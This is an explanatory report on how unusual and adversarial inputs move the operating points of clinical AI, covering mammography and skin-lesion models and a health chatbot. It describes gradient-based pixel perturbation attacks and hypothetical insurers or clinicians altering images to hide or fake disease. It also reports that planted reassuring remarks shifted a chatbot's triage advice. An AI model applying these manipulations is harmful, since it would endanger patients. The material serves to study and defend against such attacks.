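# How adversarial and unusual inputs shift the operating points of clinical AI decision support

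## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient a finding, a risk score or a recommendation about a case. Much of it works in two steps. First, a model processes data about the case, such as an image, blood results or a page of notes, and produces a number. The system then flags the case if the number is at or above a fixed threshold and gives the all-clear if it is below.

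*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports how the breast screening service in Aberdeen ran a commercial AI product called Mia alongside its radiologists in 2023. Mia computes a malignancy score between 0 and 1 from a woman's mammogram, and recommends recall (an invitation to come back for more tests) if the score is above a preset threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a woman of 60 who comes for routine screening scores 0.41, so Mia recommends recall. With a slightly sharper image, her score might have been 0.39 and Mia would have recommended no recall, although her breast would be the same. If the radiologists had also seen nothing, she would have waited three years for her next mammogram, which is the usual interval in the UK programme.

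A missed finding, or false negative, occurs when the system does not flag a woman who has cancer. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when it flags a woman who does not have cancer. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a false alarm burdens the woman and takes up staff time. A missed finding can delay the diagnosis until the cancer becomes apparent between two screening rounds or the next round finds it at a later stage.

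### Counting the errors

Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, give an example with 100 test cases, 10 of them diseased.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 5 | 5 (missed findings) | 10 |
| Disease absent | 10 (false alarms) | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 80 of 90, or 89%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 5 of 15, or 33%. Prevalence, the share of all cases with the disease, is 10%. The system is right in 85 of the 100 cases, but a system that never flagged anyone would be right in 90.

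Sensitivity and specificity each use a single row of the table. The positive predictive value uses both rows, so it depends heavily on prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but 1% of the 10,000 people tested have the disease, the system flags 50 of the 100 who have it and 1,100 of the 9,900 who do not. The positive predictive value then drops from 33% to about 4%.

Breast screening is in roughly this position. Among the 10,889 women in Aberdeen, routine reading found 106 cancers and the extra review that Mia prompted found 11 more, so about 1.1% of the women had a cancer detected. At the threshold in live use, Mia flagged 14.6% of mammograms, or about 1,590. Even if these included all 117 cancers, only about 7% of the flags would have been correct. De Vries and colleagues report that 21.9% of the radiologists' own recalls were correct.

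All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the system flag more people, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, and specificity falls or stays the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

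The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason a hospital can't use it to work out how many patients the system will miss. It depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by 0.1, the AUC stays the same, but at a threshold of 0.40 the system now flags patients it had cleared with scores between 0.30 and 0.40. Kulkarni and colleagues add that the AUC can make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare.

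In a calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. A threshold chosen by treating its scores as probabilities will then be in the wrong place.

### What an operating point belongs to

An operating point is the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a system has at its chosen threshold on a given population of inputs. The threshold is a setting, but the resulting sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the scores of diseased and disease-free cases fall, which depends on the inputs. The operating point can therefore move when the inputs change, even if the model and threshold stay the same. Vendors and hospitals tend to speak as if the operating point were itself a setting.

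In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on 3,221 screening cases from one make of scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then ran it unchanged on images from three other makes. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity shifted. On one scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. It rose to 0.651 when the researchers realigned the new scores with the old distribution. Realignment keeps the order of the cases and so cannot alter the AUC; the index rose because the old threshold had been in the wrong place for the new scores.

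The images from that scanner came from Hungary and the reference images from the UK, so the women differed as well as the scanner. The balance between the two rates had also shifted on the other two scanners. Realignment barely changed the index there because one rate gained about as much as the other lost, so a single summary number can hide a change that matters to patients.

The expected calibration error, an average gap between the scores and the observed frequency of disease, also rose, from 0.13 on the reference images to 0.29 on images from an unseen scanner. An acquisition shift is a change in how a hospital produces its inputs, such as a new scanner, a new tissue stain or an update to the image-processing software. To avoid such a shift, staff in Aberdeen paused hardware and software changes to the mammography machines for the length of the study.

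### Different jobs, different thresholds

The right operating point depends on what the software is for. Triage software, which sorts cases by urgency or decides which need less human attention, should have near-perfect sensitivity, and Roschewitz and colleagues accept that its specificity may be low. A false alarm means a radiologist looks at a normal image, whereas a case with a missed finding may go to the back of the queue or get fewer readers. In breast screening, software used as a second reader works alongside a human who has also read the images, and a further reader reviews any disagreements. Too many false alarms would overwhelm that process, so the software's sensitivity and specificity should be close to a human reader's.

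Software that matches human performance can still miss many cancers. In a Danish cohort of 257,671 mammograms, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* puts the first reader's sensitivity at 63.7% and specificity at 97.8%. The researchers tried two thresholds for the software, one that matched the reader's sensitivity and one that matched the specificity. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* explains that if the software replaced the first reader, matching sensitivity would keep the number of missed cancers about the same, and matching specificity would do the same for false recalls.

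The Aberdeen evaluation used four thresholds on one model, Mia. When Mia acted as an extra reader, after two radiologists had decided against recall, the live threshold sent 1,345 mammograms back for another review. Senior readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. A stricter threshold would have sent back 896 and found 10 of the 11. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 449 more reviews depends on values and resources, and measures such as net benefit (true positives minus false positives weighted by their relative harm, per person tested) are meant to make that judgement explicit. The main workflow used a more sensitive threshold than either of these extra-reader thresholds to decide which mammograms could do without a second human reader.

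Thresholds for a single vendor's products can differ widely. Lunit's mammography software gives scores up to 100. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study, the threshold was 40, which earlier work had chosen to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the developer's recommended threshold was 10, and the threshold that matched the human readers' specificity was 4.5. The thresholds of 40 and 4.5 were both set to match human specificity, but with different cases and readers. A programme also can't simply recall every woman with a top score. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates that doing so with a system whose top score is 10 would recall around 10% of women, two to four times the normal rate there.

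### Risk scores and language models

Unlike mammography software, which classifies images, some decision support computes a risk score from the health record, such as the chance that a patient will die within two months. The inputs to such a score can change without any new machine. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* reports that an upgrade of the electronic record at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, altered the inputs to a model; a monitoring system caught the change and staff corrected the mappings. Researchers there also found that some lung cancer patients were outliving the predictions of a two-month mortality model. US regulators had approved a new drug, pembrolizumab, between the model's training and testing. These patients' scores could become false alarms without changing, because the patients were living longer.

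Language models, the third kind, read and write text, and a chatbot built on one usually gives a verdict with no score or adjustable threshold. Counting its errors in both directions still gives an implied operating point. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. The tool had four possible answers, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department, which implies a sensitivity of 48%. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care, it recommended more than that.

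The 48% should be interpreted cautiously because those 64 responses came from just two clinical scenarios, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. On a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool missed none in 128 responses. The implied sensitivity was 48% or 100% depending on which emergencies the researchers chose, although the threshold did not change. Other chatbots make fewer errors on other questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave respiratory cases too little urgency in 4.7% of its answers and too much in 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1.

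### Adversarial and unusual inputs

An unusual input is an unmanipulated one that differs from the data used to set the threshold. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have not settled on a standard definition of adversarial inputs, as Goodfellow acknowledges in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), but he also emphasizes intent. In his account, the alteration need not be small, invisible or even successful, because if only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100% by definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) likewise argues that who supplied the input matters, rather than any special property of it.

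Deliberate changes to an input usually differ from accidental ones in how they are produced. *A Research Agenda* (2019) describes the common research set-up, in which an attacker takes a real image *x* and adds a change *η* that moves no pixel by more than a small amount *ε*. The attacker looks for the change within that limit that most increases the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) did this to medical images by working out which direction raises the loss for each pixel, moving every pixel slightly that way, bringing the image back within the limit, and repeating. A new scanner changes images without any such search. It often moves the scores of diseased and disease-free cases in the same direction (a common shift), whereas an attacker can try to move each altered case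 towards the wrong side of the threshold (a targeted shift).

Even that set-up understates what an attacker can do, because the starting image is still a random one. A real attacker could pick the starting image too. Finlayson and colleagues point to cases on which specialists disagree, where expert review would struggle to detect tampering. If the model is unsure as well, its score will lie near the threshold and need only a small push. The attacker also needs no access to the model's training or to the computers that run it, only the ability to submit data. (Corrupting the training data changes the model itself and is a different problem.)

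Adversarial and unusual inputs may exploit the same weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on maliciously altered images and errors on randomly corrupted ones are manifestations of the same phenomenon. That seems a good reason to study them together, but it does not mean they are equally frequent, because a deliberate search will find errors that random corruption would rarely cause.

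*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* describes a skin-lesion model trained on pictures taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. The model missed 77 of 195 cancerous or precancerous lesions when given ordinary close-up photographs, compared with 23 when given dermoscope pictures. The close-up photographs were clearly unusual inputs rather than adversarial ones, because nobody had tampered with them.

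A surgeon's pen mark is harder to classify as unusual or adversarial, because a person did alter the picture. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical ink. With the ink, sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, or one more melanoma caught out of 23, and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, or 41 more false alarms among 107 harmless moles. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The researchers suspect that many melanomas in the training images carried such marks. A surgeon who marks a mole before an operation isn't trying to influence the software, so the image is unusual. An identical image would be adversarial if a clinic had drawn the mark to justify a removal it could bill for.

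A reassuring remark in a patient's history can also change how urgent a case is judged to be. Ramaswamy and colleagues added lines such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to some cases and falsely alarming ones to others. Where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both defensible, these remarks raised the share of responses that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 shifts across cases with and without remarks, 21 were towards less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect in clear cases, much as a small change in a score matters only near the threshold. When patients repeat in good faith what friends and relatives tell them, the input is at most unusual. It becomes adversarial when someone plants the remark to get a particular answer.

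Upcoding, in which a hospital enters diagnosis codes to raise a bill, is deliberate but aimed at payment rather than at a clinical model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it is arguably already an adversarial attack on the algorithms that decide payment, and they note that each code can be truthful even when the combination brings in an abnormally high sum. If a model that predicts a patient's risk of death is later run on the same record, its score may rise because the record contains more diagnoses than the records used to set the threshold. For that model the codes are an unusual input rather than an adversarial one, because the person who entered them was thinking only of the insurer.

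## In theory: how a changed input moves a result across a fixed threshold

A changed input alters the result only if it moves the score across the threshold. To calculate how often this happens in a simple hypothetical test, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 among people without the disease and 2 among people with it. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the system flags anyone who scores 1 or more.

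The threshold lies one standard deviation below the diseased mean and one above the disease-free mean, so sensitivity and specificity are both 84.1%. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. The difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is 92.1%. If 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease, the system misses 16 of those cases and raises 1,571 false alarms among the other 9,900 people.

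These scores have no upper or lower limit, whereas Mia's run from 0 to 1. The difference doesn't matter here because many models first compute a score with no limits and then convert it to one from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the cases, so a threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

### A common shift

Suppose a new scanner raises every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same. Sensitivity rises to 93.3% and specificity falls to 69.1%. Among the same 10,000 people, missed findings drop from 16 to 7, and false alarms nearly double to 3,054. If the scanner lowers every score by 0.5 instead, sensitivity is 69.1% and specificity 93.3%, with 31 missed findings and 661 false alarms.

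When scores rise by 0.5, only people who previously scored between 0.5 and 1 cross the threshold. The gain and the loss are unequal because that range contains 15.0% of disease-free people but only 9.2% of diseased people, as it lies closer to the disease-free mean.

The AUC stays at 92.1% in both cases because the patients' ranking doesn't change. Moving the threshold by the same 0.5 brings both rates back to 84.1%. Roschewitz and colleagues made this kind of repair when they realigned the scores from a new scanner with the old distribution.

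A real scanner is unlikely to shift every score by the same amount. Suppose the average shift is zero, but individual scores move up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, regardless of whether the patient is ill. The scores then spread out a little more, sensitivity and specificity both fall to 81.4%, and the AUC falls to 89.7%. Changing the threshold cannot undo that loss, though sensitivity and specificity each drop by less than three percentage points. Shifts of the same size do far more damage when someone chooses them deliberately.

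### A targeted shift

Suppose an attacker lowers every diseased score by 0.5 and raises every disease-free score by 0.5. The means are now 1.5 and 0.5. Sensitivity and specificity both fall to 69.1%, and the AUC falls to 76.0%. Among the 10,000 people, there are now 31 missed findings and 3,054 false alarms. Both kinds of error increase, whereas a common shift increases one and reduces the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would bring sensitivity back to 84.1% but reduce specificity to 50%.

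A cleverer rule for reading the scores would not help either. If an attacker can turn a diseased case and a disease-free case into the same input, any rule must classify both the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) sets out this argument in general form. An attacker who can move each score by up to 0.5 can make any two scores equal if they are no more than 1 apart. For instance, a diseased score of 1.4 and a disease-free score of 0.7 can both become 1.05.

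With equal numbers of diseased and disease-free people, 61.7% of each group can be paired off in this way. Each pair contains at least one error, so at least 30.9% of all verdicts will be wrong. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that a threshold halfway between the two means achieves this minimum. In their notation the means are *μ*₀ and *μ*₁, the standard deviation is *σ* and the attacker's limit is *ε*. The error rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

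((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/2 − *ε*)/*σ*

which in the example is (1 − 0.5)/1, or 0.5. The chance of exceeding 0.5 is 30.9%, which leaves 69.1% of each group with the right verdict. The old threshold of 1 was therefore already the best one available, at least if a missed finding is no worse than a false alarm and the two groups are equally large. In medicine neither condition usually holds.

If the attacker's limit reaches 1, half the distance between the means, the two groups of scores coincide. The best policy is then to ignore the score and flag everyone or no one, which is wrong half the time when the groups are equally large. If the limit exceeds 1, a system that keeps using its threshold does worse than one that ignores the score.

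The best threshold stays where it was only because the two groups have the same spread. When the spreads differ, Pydi and Jog find that the best threshold depends on how far the attacker can move the scores. A hospital that sets its threshold on unaltered cases then has the wrong one for altered cases, and a threshold that suits altered cases is somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones.

### Hiding disease or creating it

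The attacker has to know who is ill to push every case the wrong way. An attacker who lowers every score without knowing this produces the common shift of −0.5. An attacker may also want only one kind of error. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The insurer adds noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. They also imagine a dermatologist who alters pictures of harmless moles so that a model will confirm the need for surgery.

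If the insurer lowers only the diseased scores, by 0.5 each, sensitivity falls to 69.1% and specificity stays at 84.1%. If the dermatologist raises only the disease-free scores by the same amount, specificity falls to 69.1% and sensitivity stays at 84.1%. The AUC is 85.6% in both cases. Changing the threshold can raise one rate only by lowering the other, so it can't restore both.

| Change to the scores | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Specificity once a new threshold restores 84.1% sensitivity |
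|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| All raised by 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| All lowered by 0.5 | 69.1% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Diseased lowered, disease-free raised | 69.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Only diseased lowered | 69.1% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 69.1% |
| Only disease-free raised | 84.1% | 69.1% | 85.6% | 69.1% |

The insurer's choice of mildly positive images makes sense because the only diseased people it can push below the threshold are the 15.0% who score between 1 and 1.5. Altering the other diseased people's images would not add any missed findings, but it would lower the AUC further.

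A deliberate change can also raise the scores of ill and healthy patients alike. In another of these imagined cases, an ophthalmologist sticks a specially computed patch on the camera lens to make every patient look diseased. A higher threshold would correct for this if the scores kept their order, but a patch strong enough to push every score to the top of the scale might destroy that order.

All of these actors are hypothetical. This kind of calculation cannot show whether anyone with such a motive also has access to a hospital's images and the skill to alter them.

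### How small changes to pixels add up

The shift of 0.5 has so far been an assumption. For an image model, its size depends on what the attacker may do to the pixels and on how strongly the score responds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard definition of a bounded perturbation. With *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss, the attacker's search for the worst change *η* to an image *x*, with no pixel changed by more than *ε*, becomes:

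maximise *L*(*x* + *η*, *y*), with |*η*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

Mądry and colleagues, like many other researchers, use this limit, but they allow for others because the aim is to capture which images look alike to a person. The loss grows as the score falls for a diseased image and as it rises for a disease-free one. Maximising the loss therefore pushes each score towards the wrong side of the threshold, which is again the targeted shift.

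To estimate how far the score can move, let *g*ᵢ be the gradient for pixel *i*, meaning the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the changes are small, the score moves by roughly the sum of *g*ᵢ*η*ᵢ over all pixels. An attacker who wants a higher score brightens each pixel that has a positive gradient by *ε* and darkens each pixel that has a negative one by *ε*. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by about

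*ε* × (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|)

where *n* is the number of pixels. Reversing all the changes lowers the score by the same amount. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the same formula for the loss. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the formula is exact. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried it on a logistic regression, a simple model of that type, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With *ε* at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate was 99%.

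A much smaller limit is enough in the worked example. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the gradients average 0.001 in absolute size, and *ε* is 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Each pixel moves the score by an average of only 0.00001, but together they move it by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, which is 0.5.

The number of pixels is realistic. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shrink chest X-rays and skin images to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, before their models process them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*. The average gradient of 0.001, however, is a made-up figure that gives 0.5. Gradients differ between models and between images, so the size of the shift in a real product has to be measured.

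Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that larger images make neural networks more vulnerable to adversarial changes. They prove that in many common types of network, before training, the sum of the absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In their experiments, the pattern persisted after training unless they strongly penalised large gradients. If the example followed this rule, an image of 448 by 448 pixels would have four times as many pixels, and the shift in scores would double to 1.0, enough to make the two groups coincide.

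### Random noise and new scanners

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel out. Assuming all the gradients have the same absolute size, the score typically moves by about 0.002. An attack moves it 224 times as far, a factor roughly equal to the square root of the number of pixels (50,000). *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a square-root relation of this kind for linear models. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to other models, provided the boundary between the two verdicts is nearly flat around the image.

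Fawzi and colleagues also study an attacker who can combine only a small random selection of the possible directions of change. With 1% as many directions as there are pixels, the smallest change that flips the verdict is only about ten times larger than for an unrestricted attacker. An attacker therefore doesn't need precise control over every pixel, and the change may still be too small for a person to notice.

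Unlike random noise, a new scanner changes many pixels in a consistent way. Suppose it makes every pixel 0.01 brighter, and 60% of the gradients are positive and 40% negative, all of the same size. Most of the effects cancel, but the score still rises by 0.1. If the scanner makes every pixel 0.05 brighter, the score rises by 0.5, as much as under the attack. This takes a change five times larger at each pixel, which is possible because the attacker's limit is meant to keep the change hidden and doesn't apply to scanner differences.

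This also explains why scanners tend to shift all scores by a similar amount. In a linear model, adding the same change to every image moves every score by the same amount, whether or not the person is ill. In a neural network, the gradients vary from image to image, so the shifts scatter around an average and the AUC may fall somewhat.

### How far to trust the estimate

The formula uses only the slope of the score at the original image, and the slope may change between that image and the altered one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the terms the formula omits could in principle dominate for changes of realistic size, although they did not in their experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts more doubt on this approximation. It tests whether an image and its altered version lie in one region where the network behaves like a linear model. They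 usually did not, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

That finding counts against the theory of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. It is weaker evidence against the estimate, because a score can change slope many times and still end up close to the value the formula gives. An attacker also doesn't have to rely on a single estimate. The attack that Finlayson and colleagues used recalculates the gradients after every small step, so it can adjust as the slope changes.

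Mądry and colleagues checked whether such step-by-step attacks come close to the worst case. On handwritten digits and small photographs, they restarted the attack from up to 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses were nearly always similar. They take this as evidence that attackers who rely on gradients will not find anything much worse. But they can't rule out a rare, more damaging change that the search missed, so the damage measured in an attack experiment is a lower bound on the worst case.

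### When only some inputs change

All the figures so far assume that every input changes. If only a share *q* of the diseased cases changes, the sensitivity that a hospital observes is a weighted average:

observed sensitivity = (1 − *q*) × old sensitivity + *q* × new sensitivity

Specificity follows the same rule, with *q* as the share of disease-free cases that change. If one of five equally busy clinics installs a scanner that lowers scores by 0.5, *q* is 20% and sensitivity across the five falls from 84.1% to 81.1%. At the clinic with the new scanner, sensitivity falls to 69.1%, so the average greatly understates the problem there.

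Attacks may be much rarer than scanner changes. If an attacker alters 1% of cases with the targeted shift, sensitivity and specificity both fall from 84.1% to 84.0%, and the AUC falls from 92.1% to 92.0%. This adds one missed finding for about every 670 people with the disease. A hospital would need more than 200,000 diseased cases to make the margin of error on its sensitivity as small as this change. But for a person with the disease whose image is altered, the chance of a missed finding rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

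Even a perfect attack would be hard to detect from average performance if it affected few cases. Finlayson and colleagues altered every image in their test sets (*q* = 100%) and, with full access to the models, reduced the AUC to 0.000 on all three diagnostic tasks. If an equally effective attack affected 1% of cases in the example, observed sensitivity would still be 83.3%.

These small effects depend on the attacker choosing cases without regard to disease. In the example of 10,000 people, an attacker who alters 1% of the images at random changes 100, of which about one will belong to a person with the disease. If the attacker instead finds and alters the images of all 100 people who have the disease, *q* is 100% for sensitivity and zero for specificity. Sensitivity then falls to 69.1%, although 99% of the images are untouched.

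## How false alarms and missed findings are weighed

Whether a shift in the scores does harm depends on how many people it affects and how badly. In the hypothetical test described above, scores average 0 in people without the disease and 2 in people with it, and the system flags anyone who scores 1 or more. Now suppose 200 of the 10,000 people screened have the disease, twice as many as before.

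| Change to the scores | Missed findings | False alarms | Correct verdicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 1,555 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| All raised by 0.5 | 13 | 3,024 | 69.6% | 92.1% |
| All lowered by 0.5 | 62 | 655 | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Diseased lowered, disease-free raised | 62 | 3,024 | 69.1% | 76.0% |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is highest when every score has dropped, even though the system then misses nearly twice as many people with the disease. This is because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and there are 49 people without the disease for every person with it. The AUC does not help either, because it is the same in the first three rows.

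### Expected cost

To compare the rows, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed finding. If that number is *w*, the expected cost, measured in false alarms, is

cost = *w* × missed findings + false alarms

If *w* is 50, the original system's weighted error total is 32 × 50 + 1,555, or 3,155. The total is 3,674 after the upward shift and 3,755 after the downward shift, so both are worse than no shift. If *w* is 100, the original total is 4,755, the upward shift lowers it to 4,324, and the downward shift raises it to 6,855. At this weight, the scanner fault that causes the upward shift improves the system by this measure.

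The upward shift prevents about 18 missed findings (before rounding) and adds 1,469 false alarms, so it is an improvement if one miss is worse than about 80 false alarms. The downward shift adds 30 missed findings and prevents 900 false alarms, so it is an improvement if one miss is less bad than 30 false alarms. If a miss is given a weight between 30 and 80 false alarms, the original system is the best of the three. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a common shift has done harm until it has stated a weight. The targeted shift in the last row adds both kinds of error, so it is worse than the original at every weight.

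### Threshold probability

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) start from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. They assume that this threshold probability reveals how the patient weighs false alarms against missed disease. People rarely think of that tradeoff as a ratio, such as 50 false alarms per missed cancer.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the derivation. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of disease. Treating the person brings a gain *P* if the disease is present and a loss *L* if it is absent. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, that is, if *pP* > (1 − *p*)*L*. At the threshold probability *p*ₜ the two sides are equal, so

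*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ) = *L*/*P*, which gives *p*ₜ = *L*/(*L* + *P*)

If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold probability is 1/51, or about 2%. Flagging 51 people with that risk finds one case and causes 50 false alarms on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold probability is 1/101, or about 1%.

By the same reasoning, a hospital's threshold implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms, even if nobody at the hospital chose that weight. In the example, a person who scores exactly 1 has a 2% risk of disease, because that score is equally common in both groups and leaves the 2% prevalence unchanged. A threshold of 1 is therefore the best choice if a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.5, a person who now scores 1 would have scored 0.5 before, and the risk at the threshold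 is only 0.7%. A hospital that keeps the threshold at 1 is then acting as if a miss were as bad as 133 false alarms. If the scanner instead lowers every score by 0.5, the risk at the threshold is 5.3%, and keeping the threshold treats a miss as being as bad as 18 false alarms.

A change in prevalence has a similar effect. If only 1% of people have the disease, a score of 1 means a 1% risk, and using the same threshold treats a missed finding as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

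Many researchers set the threshold where Youden's index is highest. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that this amounts to setting the threshold probability equal to the prevalence. In their example of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, the index was highest at a predicted risk of 30.6%. That threshold is right only for someone who thinks a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For people who weigh the two errors noticeably differently, treating everyone or no one soon became the better policy.

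### Net benefit

Once the threshold probability is known, the net benefit of a system tested on *n* people is

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

The last factor is the odds at the threshold, or 1/*w*. If *w* is 50, the original system finds 168 cases, and its false alarms offset the equivalent of 31 of them. Its net benefit is 0.0137, equivalent to finding 137 cases among 10,000 people with no false alarms. That figure drops to 126 cases after the upward shift, 125 after the downward shift and 78 after the targeted one. Expected cost gives the same ranking because both measures use the same weight.

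Net benefit also makes it easy to compare using a system with having none. Here, the net benefit of flagging no one is zero, and that of flagging everyone is equivalent to four cases. All four versions of the system do better than both when *w* is 50. Flagging everyone would be better than using the original system only if *w* were above about 260, but after the targeted shift that value falls to about 110.

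A test can fail this comparison without any shift. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, imagine 100 men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 25 have high-grade cancer. A new test is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Using it to select men for biopsy would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer accepts nine unnecessary ones, so *w* is 9. The net benefit is then 16.7% for biopsying all the men and 16.4% for using the test, so the doctor should ignore the test. If *w* were 4, the figures would be 6.3% and 9.5%, and the test would be worth using.

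The threshold probability applies to a patient's actual risk, so the model's scores must be calibrated. In an example from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer hears that his risk is 4% and declines a biopsy.

### Weights in breast screening

One way to find a weight is to infer it from what doctors already do. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, studies software that removes low-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them. Its US weight is 162 false alarms per missed cancer, give or take 14%. This figure comes from earlier work, which assumed that experienced radiologists already recall the right number of women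 and estimated the weight from the slope of their ROC curve. For European programmes in which two radiologists read each mammogram, Fan and colleagues estimate 111.

Fan and colleagues apply the European weight to a Norwegian simulation in which software removed the 70% of mammograms with the lowest scores. Recalls fell from 3.2% to 1.2% of examinations, and detected cancers fell from 0.61% to 0.53%. Per 10,000 examinations, there were 192 fewer false recalls and eight fewer cancers found, or 24 false recalls avoided for each cancer missed. This is clearly a bad exchange under the European weight, which counts one missed cancer as equal to 111 false recalls, although the overall measure of utility fell by only about 10%. They suggest that the reading time saved might make up for the loss, but they do not estimate the value of that time.

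A weight inferred from practice cannot show that the practice is wrong. If American radiologists recall too many women out of fear of lawsuits, the figure of 162 reflects that fear. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate varies with the statistical model used for the ROC curve and with how researchers establish who had cancer.

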